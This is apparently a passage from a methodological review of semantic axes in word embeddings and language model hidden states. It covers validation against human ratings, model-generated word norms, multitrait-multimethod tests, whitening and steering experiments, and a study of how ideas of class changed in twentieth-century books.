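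*One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a short prompt also helps some text-embedding models, making their vectors match human judgements of word similarity more closely. Many such models learn from pairs of sentences, so a single word may be an unusual input for them. One model with 8 billion parameters did poorly on bare words, while another with only 110 million handled them well.

Kozlowski and Boutyline used layer 8 of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), about 30% of the way through the model, and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 (70 billion), halfway through. They chose these layers after preliminary tests of where semantic structure emerged clearly. If those tests used the same ratings, the final correlations are slightly too high. Choosing the layer on half of the scales and testing it on the other half would avoid this.

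All 360 words could be used this time, since averaging also works for words of several tokens. On the 32 scales, the correlations ran from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. The smaller Llama model did slightly better than the larger one. Two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, gave similar results. A larger model may contain more information about a word that an axis can't measure, because an axis captures only what lies along the average difference between ten pairs of antonyms.

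Hidden states appear to do better than input vectors, whose best correlations were around 0.7. But the two papers used different sets of words and scales, and their main results come from different model families. Both papers analysed the same two Llama models, so comparing the methods on the 301 shared words would show which does better for those models. Measuring how much either method improves on word2vec would also require scoring the same words with the same antonyms in word2vec.

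### Asking a model for a rating

Someone with access to a chatbot can skip the axis and ask it to rate a word from 1 to 9. Psychologists call published average ratings of words norms, and several teams now use language models to generate them. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, asked GPT-4o for such ratings. They did not use only the number it printed. Where $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $k$, they calculated

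$$\text{rating} = \sum_k k\,p_k.$$

GPT-4o rated how concrete "shoot a film" is on a scale from 1 to 5, assigning a probability of 0.646 to 4, 0.346 to 3, and almost nothing to the other ratings. The average weighted by these probabilities is 3.66, which is more informative than the most likely rating, 4, alone.

Martínez and colleagues compared the ratings with three sets of human norms, collected by Amy Warriner and colleagues, by Graham Scott and colleagues, and by Saif Mohammad. They also included older estimates that Geoff Hollis and colleagues had made by fitting a regression on word2vec vectors to the Warriner ratings. The correlations were:

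| Property and source of the estimates | Warriner | Scott | Mohammad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence, regression on word2vec | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Valence, GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Arousal, regression on word2vec | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Arousal, GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

For valence, GPT-4o agreed with each human dataset about as well as the human datasets agreed with one another (correlations of 0.86 to 0.92). Asking GPT-4o worked better than the regression, but the gap was small given that the regression used word vectors from 2013. For arousal, the three human datasets correlated with one another at only 0.54 to 0.68, so a model cannot match all of them closely.

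GPT-4o's correlations for valence match or exceed the best ones for axes in language models, and its correlations for arousal fall within the axes' range. This doesn't show that asking a model for ratings is generally better than using axes, because valence is among the easiest properties to recover by any method and researchers didn't build the axes in GPT-4o. A fair comparison would require asking the Llama models to rate the 360 survey words on all 32 scales.

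Results are weaker for a wider range of properties. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to rate thousands of words on 13 properties. The models generally agreed with people more on valence, arousal and concreteness, less on gender and dominance, and least on the senses. For taste, people gave "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 and GPT-4o gave it 4.49, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gave it 0.01.

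The weak result for gender is surprising, because axes in static embeddings do best on gender. The choice of words probably explains part of the difference. Studies of axes often used first names and occupations, which vary widely in gender, while these norms cover general vocabulary. Companies also train chatbots to avoid stereotypes, which could make their answers about gender less like people's.

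Models also disagree with one another about gender. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, collected 74.9 million ratings from ten models for over 100,000 words on 14 norms. They divided the rating that model $j$ gives word $i$ on its $k$th try into several parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau_i$ is the part of a word's rating shared across models, $\beta_j$ is a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, $\iota_{ij}$ is the model's deviation specific to that word, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is random variation between tries. On average, $\tau_i$ accounted for 32.1% of the variance and $\iota_{ij}$ for 16.9%, but the share for $\iota_{ij}$ was 4.8% for valence and 34.0% for gender.

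The shares can be turned into an expected correlation between two models. Averaging many tries removes the random variation, and a constant tendency to rate high or low doesn't affect a correlation. What remains is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\iota^2} = \frac{32.1}{32.1 + 16.9} \approx 0.66.$$

Two models that answer the same question about the same words would typically agree only moderately, even if a researcher repeats the question many times. The models agreed with people to a similar degree, with average correlations over the 14 norms ranging from 0.48 for the worst model to 0.67 for the best.

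High agreement with published norms may also come partly from memorisation, since many norms are freely available online and may be in a model's training data. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, therefore recommend testing a model on newly collected ratings. They also advise against publishing model-generated norms without human validation, and note that small changes to a prompt can change the answers. In their example, GPT-4o's ratings of word familiarity had a correlation of 0.8 with people's. Further training on human ratings raised it to 0.9, but this required collecting some ratings first. Memorisation is probably less of a problem for an axis, because building one never involves asking the model for a rating.

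### Associations a model does not state

A researcher can also measure which words a model predicts will come next, without asking it for a judgement. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) gave models a prompt stating that certain words are associated, followed by the target word and "and". It recorded how strongly the model predicted each word on a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, and rescaled these predictions to probabilities that add up to 1. The target's score is the average probability of the pleasant words minus that of the unpleasant ones. The pleasant and unpleasant words serve as pole words, but the method uses the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors.

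For 399 words, the scores had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.71 with people's ratings of pleasantness, depending on the model. The researchers also asked one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, for ratings directly. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the model's predictions. The two methods measure related things but are not interchangeable, even within the same model and on a property as easy as pleasantness.

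*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) compares the probabilities that language models assign to whole sentences, such as one calling an oven hot and one calling it cold. In all nine models tested, the probabilities separated things that people describe with one word from things they describe with its opposite. This test is easier than matching graded ratings, since nearly everyone considers ovens hot. The test could not show whether a model correctly places a lukewarm bath between an oven and a freezer.

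### Text, model and public belief

Unlike a static embedding trained on one newspaper, which describes that newspaper, the axes in Llama and Qwen describe the models themselves. This is because the models' training text is a vast mixture that the developers have not fully disclosed, and later training as chatbots changes the vectors again. Historians therefore cannot use these axes to learn how writers in the 1950s saw the rich. They can use a language model to score passages from the 1950s, as Lucy and colleagues did with forum posts, but the scores will still partly reflect what the model learned from other text. Replacing the target word with "person" only partly solves this problem, because how the model processes the rest of the sentence also depends on its training.

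A model's stated rating is its answer to a particular question, so it reflects the effects of chatbot training. That training may change what the model says about gender or race more than it changes the associations in its hidden states. A gap between a model's stated ratings and its axis scores would therefore be worth studying, although it could also mean that the axis is a poor measure.

Neither method measures public belief by itself. The agreement with the modern survey shows that some axes track Americans' average opinions about common words, but not how much people disagree or what people elsewhere think. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that repeated ratings from a language model vary less than ratings from different people. This is expected when one model replaces a whole sample of people, but it makes the spread of a model's answers a poor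 guide to public disagreement.

Language models also understate how much countries differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared each society's survey results on 150 everyday scenarios with estimates from four models. The estimated differences between societies were less than half as large as the measured ones. A correlation would not reveal this, because it stays the same when every difference is halved.

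Models can also miss changes that matter to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), rewording the items in a rating task to change their meaning moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4's by 0.42. A model that reproduces existing ratings well may therefore still be wrong about a new question, so researchers who want to know public opinion on it still need to survey at least some people.

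## Whether different axes measure different things

A kind–cruel axis can match people's ratings of kindness fairly well just by sorting good from bad. Suppose ratings of kindness correlate at 0.8 with ratings of goodness, and the axis correlates at 0.8 with goodness but has no other connection with kindness. Its correlation with the kindness ratings would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. In the test against the 1958 ratings, a correlation above 0.60 put an axis among the best six of twenty.

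In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about text measures in general. They argue that a measure's correlation of 0.7 with human labels can come entirely from some other property. Their example is a program that agrees with people about which posts are toxic because both flag African American dialect. They also coded 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts in text. Eleven fully reported the reliability of their measure. None fully demonstrated discriminant validity, although eleven offered partial evidence.

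### Comparing each axis with every scale

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a test for this problem in 1959, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. It requires several properties and at least two ways of measuring each one. For semantic axes, the two ways can be projection scores and human ratings. The researcher correlates every axis with every rating scale instead of only with its own. In an invented example, the result might be:

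| Axis | Kindness ratings | Beauty ratings | Strength ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind–cruel | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Beautiful–ugly | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Strong–weak | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

The strong–weak axis has the lowest correlation with its own scale, but it is the only one that clearly measures something different from the others. The kind–cruel axis correlates slightly better with beauty ratings than with kindness ratings, and replacing it with the beautiful–ugly axis would make little difference to a researcher's results.

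It helps to read such a table down the columns as well as along the rows. If the beauty ratings contain less noise than the others, nearly every axis will correlate better with them, which makes comparisons along a row misleading. Comparisons down a column avoid this problem because they all use the same ratings.

Campbell and Fiske also set a stricter standard, which *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists when it applies their test to ergonomic assessments. Two measures of the same property should correlate more strongly than measures of different properties do, even when the measures of different properties use the same method. This standard may be too strict for semantic axes. If people's ratings of kindness and beauty correlate at 0.8, an axis for kindness would have to correlate above 0.8 with the kindness ratings to pass.

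A partial correlation asks a narrower question, whether the axis still agrees with kindness ratings among words that people consider equally good. If $x$ is the score on the axis, $y$ the kindness rating and $g$ the goodness rating, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}.$$

For the axis that tracked only goodness, the partial correlation is (0.64 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0. If the axis had correlated with kindness at 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.31, which would be evidence that the axis measured something specific to kindness.

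Holding goodness constant can remove too much, though, because being kind is one way of being good. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried their own checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. Features meant to represent a comment's topic predicted 78% of the variance in the score, which is a warning sign by their standards. But they had derived those features from word counts, and people mostly express gratitude with the word "thanks", so some of what they counted as topic was gratitude itself. Adding the score to the topic features still improved the prediction of human labels a little, raising the AUC from 0.966 to 0.983.

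### Who has run the test

Broniatowski (2022), in *Applying Word Embeddings to Measure Valence in Information Operations Targeting Journalists*, built a multitrait–multimethod matrix for embedding scores, to his knowledge the first. He studied tweets attacking a Brazilian media company and scored 58 journalists on valence, trust and moral purity. His methods were not scores and ratings, however, but four ways of training the embedding. Three started from word2vec vectors and one from GloVe vectors. The correlations between the most reliable version and each of the others were:

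| Word list | Second word2vec version | Third word2vec version | GloVe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Valence | 0.41 | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| Trust | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Random words | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

Broniatowski concluded that the three measures had convergent and discriminant validity because they correlated with one another and not with the random words. The table only partly supports this. In the comparison with the second word2vec version, scores from randomly chosen words agreed about as well as valence scores did, so the agreement on valence can't be evidence that the valence words measure valence. With the GloVe version, valence scores correlated negatively, so journalists who scored as more pleasant in one version tended to score as less pleasant in the other.

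It is also unclear whether valence, trust and purity are distinct properties. Within the most reliable version, purity correlated at 0.51 with valence and at 0.56 with trust. That version's valence and trust scores agreed less well with the same scores from the other versions, at 0.45 and 0.53 at most. The word lists create some of this overlap, since the Portuguese words for "friend" and "kind" appear on both the trust list and the positive valence list. Broniatowski found that female journalists scored as less pleasant, less trustworthy and less pure than male ones, but these three results may reflect a single difference.

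*semanticfa* (2026) groups personality questionnaire items into factors by the similarity of their text embeddings, then compares these with the factors in the answers of 874,434 people. The text-based extraversion factor matched human agreeableness at 0.52, as closely as the text-based agreeableness factor did. Comparing only the two agreeableness factors would have missed this failure to distinguish the traits.

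Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline had axis scores and ratings for 301 words on 28 scales, enough to correlate every axis with every scale in a table of 784 correlations. They report only the 28 correlations between each axis and its own scale. Joseph and Morgan's archive would allow a similar table for 17 dimensions of belief about people.

### Why low cosines do not show that axes differ

Without ratings, a researcher can still measure the angles between axes. An and colleagues did this for their 732 SemAxis axes, each of which was at that stage the difference between the vectors of two antonyms. The average absolute cosine between two axes was 0.062, with a standard deviation of 0.050. They took this to mean that the axes cover "diverse and distinct semantics".

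Directions chosen at random would have looked even more diverse. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the average size of the cosine between two random directions is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}},$$

which is 0.046 for 300 dimensions. The SemAxis axes are therefore somewhat closer together than random directions, which measure nothing. A better baseline would be the differences between randomly paired words from the same embedding. Real word vectors spread further in some directions than in others, so even meaningless pairs should give a higher average than 0.046. If they gave 0.062, the SemAxis figure would say nothing about the antonyms.

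The average can also obscure closely related pairs. The 732 axes form 267,546 pairs, most of which combine clearly different contrasts. If 1% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.5, about 2,700 pairs would be closely related, but they would add only 0.005 to the average. An and colleagues had also removed near-duplicates before calculating it.

Noise is a more basic problem, because it makes related axes look unrelated. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of an axis's squared length comes from the intended contrast and the rest from peculiarities of the pole words. If the peculiarities of two axes are unrelated, then

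$$\cos_{\text{observed}} = \cos_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}.$$

If the true cosine between two axes is 0.5 but only a fifth of each axis's squared length is signal, the observed cosine is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. The same formula gives the effect of unreliable ratings on a correlation.

For an axis made from one pair, it is realistic for the signal to make up a fifth of the squared length. The text2map guide uses PairDir to score eight pairs of soft and hard words. All eight were meant to express one contrast, so the true cosine between any two of them should be 1, but the average measured cosine was 0.17. If a low cosine were enough to show that two axes are distinct, "supple" minus "tough" and "fluffy" minus "firm" would count as distinct axes. Averaging ten such pairs for each axis would raise the signal to about two thirds of the squared length, and a true cosine of 0.5 would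 then be measured as 0.34. Cosines between axes are therefore much more informative when each axis comes from many pairs.

If two axes share the same flaw, their cosine is too high instead. Li and colleagues describe both effects by splitting each vector $e$ into a part $c$ for the concept and a part $z$ for everything else:

$$\cos(e_1, e_2) = \frac{c_1 \cdot c_2 + z_1 \cdot z_2}{\|e_1\|\,\|e_2\|}.$$

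Unrelated $z$ parts only increase the denominator, but similar ones also add to the numerator. This could have affected the class axes in *The Geometry of Culture*, where Kozlowski and colleagues found education, cultivation and morality close together and employment nearly at right angles to them. The negative prefixes that dominate the education list also occur in most of the cultivation pairs and about a third of the morality pairs, but in none of the employment pairs. If words beginning with "un-" share something besides their meaning, it would pull the education, cultivation and morality axes together. Rebuilding the axes without the pairs with negative prefixes would show how close these three remain.

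### Principal components of the scales

Researchers can also use principal component analysis to look for overlap among all the axes at once and see how many separate things they measure. The method treats each word as a point with one coordinate per axis. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and each later component is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to the earlier ones. If two axes have equal variance and a positive correlation $r$, the first component is their average, and its share of the total variance is $(1+r)/2$. At a correlation of 0.8 the share is 90%, so one number per word captures most of the variation in both axes. At a correlation of 0 the share is 50%, which is no more than either axis captures alone.

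Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline scored 301 words on 28 axes in the input vectors of three Gemma models and found that three components held between 40% and 55% of the variance. If the axes were unrelated, three components would hold about 11% (3.6% each) given a very large number of words. With only 301 words, some axes would correlate by chance, and the top three components of pure noise would hold about 17%. The observed share is far above both figures. In the survey ratings, three components held even more of the variance.

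The first component in the survey was plainly evaluation, running from words like "fraud" and "thief" to "graceful" and "peace". Good–bad was also the leading scale on the first component in all three Gemma models. The second component differed between the survey and the models. In the survey its extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other, which suggests a scale from weakness to power. In the models it ran from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", a scale that Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline call vibrancy. The third component was roughly activity in both, with "tornado" and "puppies" opposite "chair" and "box" in the survey.

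They also compared the relations between scales directly. For every two scales, they calculated how strongly people's ratings on the two correlated, and how strongly the corresponding axis scores correlated in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. These two sets of correlations correlated with each other at 0.82, or at 0.73 when the axis scores were for the model's whole vocabulary instead of the survey words. The cosines between the axes, which don't depend on any list of words, correlated with the survey correlations at 0.76. Many of these cosines were between 0.1 and 0.3, several times what random directions would give in a space with over a thousand dimensions.

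Part of this match is easy to achieve. Some scales start with the good end, such as kind–cruel, and others with the bad end, such as foolish–wise, so some correlations between scales are positive and others negative. An embedding that got only these signs right would do well. If the signs matched across the two sets, half were negative, and the sizes averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each set, the sets would correlate at 0.69 even if the sizes in one were unrelated to those in the other. The test would be harder if every scale started with the good end.

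*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) found a similar result with different material. It compared 19 human values, such as humility, using embeddings of questionnaire items. The correlations among the 171 pairs of values matched those in human data at 0.74. So text preserves the relations between scales well.

But this doesn't show that each axis measures its own property. Suppose that every axis measured only evaluation, potency and activity, in the right proportions for its scale. The kind–cruel axis would give a lot of weight to evaluation, and the strong–weak axis to potency. The pattern of correlations would still resemble the survey's, and every axis would still correlate with its own ratings, even though three numbers per word would be enough to work out the word's position on every axis.

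### The same analysis in hidden states

Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the analysis on the hidden states of two Llama models, using 360 words and 32 axes. Three components explained more than 70% of the variance in the word scores. When Kozlowski and Boutyline analyzed the axes directly, without the 360 words, that share fell to just over 45% in the 3-billion-parameter model and just over 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. If the axes were unrelated, three components would explain about 9%.

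The word scores overlap more than the axes do because the words vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the words' standard deviation is three times as large in one direction as in another at right angles to it, and two axes each lie halfway between these directions, on opposite sides of the wide one. The axes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but the scores on both depend partly on the wide direction and correlate at (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. Scores can therefore correlate strongly even when the axes point in unrelated directions, which is a good reason to report both the correlation and the cosine.

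The lower share in the larger model is harder to interpret. Its axes may really be more distinct, but noise may also be lowering the cosines between them, since they come from the same ten pairs of antonyms in a space with 8,192 dimensions instead of 3,072.

In both models, the first component closely matched evaluation in the survey, but the second and third matched less well. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore compared the three components jointly using canonical correlation analysis, which can rotate each set of components to best match the other. After rotation, all three dimensions agreed closely. Searching for the best match always produces some agreement, but with 32 scales, the three squared correlations would add up to only about 0.3 by chance, out of a possible 3.

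The models thus arrange the scales in roughly the same three-dimensional region as people do, but the components after the first differ in order and exact direction. This is a limited failure, because principal components depend on how much each kind of scale contributes to the total variance. Adding a few scales about colour and taste could turn the second component towards vibrancy without changing what any axis measures. Still, a researcher shouldn't assume that the second component of a model's axes is potency.

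### What whitening removes

Whitening can remove some unwanted overlap between axes. It transforms an embedding so that its words are spread equally in every direction and no two coordinates correlate. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the coordinates, each vector $w$ becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$. This shrinks the directions in which words vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch used whitening to isolate concepts in a language model, so that changing one would disturb the others less.

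In an invented example with two coordinates, the first is general goodness, with a standard deviation of 3 across words, and the second is something more specific, with a standard deviation of 1. The kind–cruel axis is (3, 1) and the beautiful–ugly axis is (3, −1), so their cosine is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 3, so the axes become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

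Whitening also changes what the axes measure. Before whitening, a word with coordinates $(x, y)$ has a dot product of $3x + y$ with the kind–cruel axis. Afterwards, the word is at $(x/3, y)$ and the dot product is $x/3 + y$. Relative to the specific part, goodness now counts a ninth as much as before. If people's ratings of how kind something is depend heavily on goodness, the whitened axis will match those ratings less well.

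Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline found that whitening cut the average correlation between axis scores and ratings by about 20%, equivalent to a fall from 0.50 to 0.40. They conclude that the overlap between axes faithfully reflects meaning and is not noise.

The result fits that conclusion, but the loss could also come from amplified noise rather than from the lost overlap. Directions in which words hardly vary may contain mostly noise, and whitening stretches them until they count as much as any other. Whitening only the directions with the most variance, and leaving the rest unchanged, would help to separate the two explanations.

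An axis's correlation with its own scale can't show whether whitening made the axes more distinct. Suppose the kind–cruel axis's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.40 with kindness ratings and from 0.48 to 0.15 with beauty ratings. The axis would predict kindness less well but distinguish it from beauty much better. Which version is better depends on the question, and choosing between them requires the correlations of every axis with every scale.

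### Moving a word along one axis

All the evidence so far consists of correlations and angles. Researchers can also intervene on a language model by changing a word's vector and checking whether the model's answers change.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline asked the Gemma models which of two antonyms they associate more with a given word, for example whether "winter" is more kind or more cruel. They recorded the probability of each antonym as the next word and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. To reduce the influence of wording, they averaged over ten pairs of antonyms per scale and both orders of presentation. Then they moved the word's input vector along the axis of another scale, such as beautiful–ugly, by 35% of the vector's length, restored its original length, and repeated the questions. This turns the vector by at most about 20 degrees, which was small enough in preliminary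 trials to keep the models' answers coherent.

Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two axes. In the smallest model, which has one billion parameters, moving a word along one of the most closely aligned axes shifted the model's answers on the other by about 10 percentage points on average. The effects were smaller in the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but the relation with the cosine was clear in all three.

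Kozlowski and Boutyline did the same with hidden states. They added a step of 33% of the vector's length at one layer, and only at the two places where the word appeared in the prompt, to avoid pushing the model directly towards an answer. Side effects again followed the cosine. They were much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 3-billion one, but the effect on the intended scale was also about ten times weaker. The weaker side effects therefore don't show that the larger model's axes are better separated, since the model was harder to steer overall.

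One of the Qwen models at first seemed to have hardly any side effects on many scales because its answers were already nearly certain. A probability that doubles from 1% to 2% changes by only one percentage point, but in log-odds, that doubling is a large change. When Kozlowski and Boutyline measured the changes in log-odds, the side effects became visible.

A line of algebra explains why the side effects should follow the cosine. If $f$ and $g$ are axes of length 1 and the step has size $\alpha$, then

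$$(w + \alpha f)\cdot g = w \cdot g + \alpha \cos(f, g).$$

Moving a word along $f$ necessarily moves it along $g$ in proportion to their cosine. With a cosine of 0.3, the word moves 30% as far along $g$ as along $f$. The experiments support the further claim that the model's answers depend on the word's position along $g$, which the algebra cannot guarantee. Projection scores are therefore more than a summary that a researcher imposes on the model.

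However, the experiments do not settle whether the axes are distinct. If the beautiful–ugly axis partly measures general goodness, moving "winter" toward "beautiful" would make it better in general, and therefore kinder. The same would happen if the axis measured beauty perfectly and the model associated beauty with kindness. The survey shows that Americans tend to rate the same things as beautiful and kind, but it does not show that someone who comes to find winter more beautiful will also find it kinder. Testing that would take an experiment that changes people's view of one property and then asks about others.

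### Three dimensions or hundreds

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans argued in 2019 that cultural meaning needs many dimensions. Kozlowski's later first-author papers emphasize how much three dimensions can capture, which conflicts less with the 2019 argument than it seems to.

One of the 2019 arguments is that even three of the axes cannot be drawn in two dimensions without distorting the angles between them. In book text, the angle was 90° between the employment and cultivation axes, 85.5° between cultivation and status, and 79.3° between employment and status. In two dimensions, the largest of three such angles has to equal the sum of the other two, but here the smaller two add up to 164.8°.

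Noise probably doesn't explain this result, although it pushes all angles towards 90°. If only a fifth of each axis's squared length were signal, the true angles would be about 90°, 67° and 22°, which very nearly fit in a plane. But each of these axes averages at least 15 pairs of words. If the pairs agreed as well as the soft and hard ones, at least about three quarters of the squared length would be signal, and the corrected angles would still need a third dimension. The argument only rules out two dimensions, though, because three axes can never need more than three.

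Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans give the stronger argument in an appendix. In the scores from their 20-scale test against the 1958 survey, three components accounted for most of the variance, much as in the students' ratings. The same was true when they scored the 50,000 most common words on those scales, so the result did not depend on the survey's vocabulary. When they instead analysed the 300 coordinates of those 50,000 words, the first component accounted for only 3.4% of the variance.

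The first analysis measures how much a particular set of 20 scales overlaps, so it could not have found more than 20 dimensions. The second measures how evenly an embedding uses all its dimensions. Kind–cruel, good–bad and beautiful–ugly can overlap heavily while the embedding also separates American from French things, or cities from states, in directions that none of the 20 scales measure. The 1958 researchers chose their scales to cover meaning as thoroughly as they could, but scales like soft–hard and fast–slow capture connotation better than fact. Both findings are consistent with Osgood's later view that such ratings mainly measure feeling.

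Three components leave out between 45% and 60% of the variance in the scores from the Gemma input vectors. It is disputed whether this remaining variance reflects what makes kindness different from beauty or is just noise. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans acknowledged the same doubt about the many small dimensions of their embedding. Their evidence that embeddings need about 200 dimensions comes from tests that include questions about capitals and verb forms, so it is little help in deciding whether an axis can distinguish kindness from beauty.

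The existing survey could provide a more direct answer. A researcher could remove the three main components of the ratings from both the ratings and the axis scores, then correlate the remainders scale by scale. If the remainder of the kind–cruel scores still correlated with the remainder of the kindness ratings, and more strongly than with the remainders of other scales, the axis would contain something specific to kindness. Even good axes would have lower correlations than the published ones, because removing the shared part leaves the noise behind. If noise made up 10% of the variance in a scale's ratings and the three components made up 70%, a third of the remainder would be noise, and even a perfect axis could correlate with it at only about 0.82.

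## What the axes show when applied to text collections

Researchers build axes to learn something about a body of text, such as how the meaning of class changed over a century or how two online communities differ. To support such conclusions, an axis has to agree with people's ratings, but the texts also have to be comparable, and the method has to make similar errors in each of them.

### A century of class in books

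Kozlowski and colleagues asked whether American ideas about class changed along with the economy during the twentieth century. They used the Google Ngrams corpus, which lists word sequences and their yearly counts from about 6% of all books ever published. They trained their embeddings on the five-word sequences, which Google includes only if they occur more than 40 times in the whole collection. The embeddings therefore reflect recurring phrases and miss wording that is unique to one author.

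In each of the ten decade embeddings, from 1900–1909 to 1990–1999, the researchers built seven axes: affluence, employment (owner or worker), status, education, cultivation, morality and gender. The coordinates in one embedding are unrelated to those in another, so the researchers tracked words' scores on the axes and the angles between axes, which depend only on directions within one embedding.

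Most of the angles between axes hardly changed. Cultivation and status were the axes closest to affluence in the 1900s, and both stayed close to it throughout the century. Employment had a much weaker link with affluence, so in these books being rich was associated more with refinement and prestige than with owning a business. Bosses leaned towards the immoral end of the morality axis.

Affluence also leaned slightly feminine, although men earned and owned more. The ten nouns with the highest affluence scores in the 1900s included "perfume", "jewels" and "gems", all strongly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues connect this to Thorstein Veblen's observation that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters. They also trained embeddings on 121 sociology journals, where affluence became associated with masculinity in the second half of the century and moved closer to ownership.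 Some of the move towards ownership could be an artefact, because the journals supplied only 47 million words for the 1900s, compared with 1.2 billion for the 1990s, and the noise from a smaller corpus lowers the cosine between related axes.

Individual words moved more than the axes did. The researchers correlated the scores of the 50,000 most common words in one decade with the same words' scores in another. Neighbouring decades mostly correlated above 0.9, but the 1900s and the 1990s correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7. Noise alone would lower the correlation between neighbouring decades as much as between distant ones, so the lower correlation between distant decades suggests that the texts really changed. At the employer end of the employment axis, "lords" and "bishop" were replaced by "speculator" and "mogul". At the worker end, two of the strongest words late in the century were "patient"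 and "expectancy". The researchers had no good explanation for these and warned against inventing one.

### How education separated from cultivation

The axes were stable, except for education. Education was only weakly linked to affluence in the 1900s, but by the 1990s it was closer to affluence than any of the other five axes were. This could have happened because educated people seemed refined and refined people seemed rich. To separate the effect of education from that of cultivation, Kozlowski and colleagues ran a regression for each decade that predicted the affluence scores of the 50,000 most common words from their education and cultivation scores.

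With all scores standardised, the coefficient for education is

$$\beta_E = \frac{r_{AE} - r_{AC}\,r_{EC}}{1 - r_{EC}^2},$$

where $A$, $E$ and $C$ stand for affluence, education and cultivation. In an invented example, affluence correlates at 0.5 with cultivation, and education correlates at 0.6 with cultivation. If affluence and education correlate at 0.2, the coefficient is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.64, or −0.16. Among equally refined words, the more educational ones are then slightly poorer. If the correlation between affluence and education rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the coefficient becomes 0.31.

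The real coefficients followed this pattern. The coefficient for education was slightly negative in the first half of the century and strongly positive by the 1990s. The researchers conclude that education had become a sign of affluence in its own right.

Census data support this. Across occupations, the correlation between average income and average years of schooling rose sharply between 1950 and 2000. The correlation between the occupations' affluence and education scores in the embeddings also began to rise in the 1950s. The census is useful evidence from outside the embeddings, but many other quantities also rose over those fifty years, and the census did not record schooling before 1940.

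Another possible cause is the choice of pole words. The poor end of the affluence axis includes "disadvantaged" and "underprivileged", though "underprivileged" enters the axis only late in the century. Academic writers often use both words about schools and pupils. As such writing became more common, it could have drawn affluence and education together even if people's ideas of wealth had not changed. Rebuilding the affluence axis without these two words would show how much of the trend depends on them.

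### What the intervals leave out

Kozlowski and colleagues calculated 90% confidence intervals for their angles. They split each decade's text at random into 20 parts, trained an embedding on each part and calculated the angle 20 times. A twentieth of the text gives a noisier result than the whole, so they reduced each result's deviation from the average, which for equal parts means dividing it by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. The interval runs from the second-lowest to the second-highest result after this scaling. For example, if the average cosine is 0.30 and these two results were originally 0.21 and 0.39, the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.32.

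A wide interval is a useful warning that a result may depend on a handful of phrases.

The shrinking is correct only if the 20 parts are independent samples. Google's public files do not identify the book a phrase came from, so the researchers could not keep each book in a single part. Phrases from one long book, or even overlapping phrases from one sentence, can end up in many parts. The parts will then resemble one another more than separate samples of books would, which makes the intervals too narrow.

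A single author can have a large effect on a corpus. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) gives the example of Lanny Budd, the hero of eleven novels that Upton Sinclair published between 1940 and 1953. In the fiction section of the corpus, "Lanny" is more frequent than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War. A random split would spread "Lanny" over all 20 parts, so the intervals would not show that the word's frequency was due to one writer.

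The intervals also leave out every error that the parts share. For example, if a decade's books include too many technical reports, each part has the same excess. Like other error bars based on retraining, the intervals do not cover the choice of pole words either. Narrow intervals therefore show only that a result is stable within this collection.

### Comparing Reddit communities

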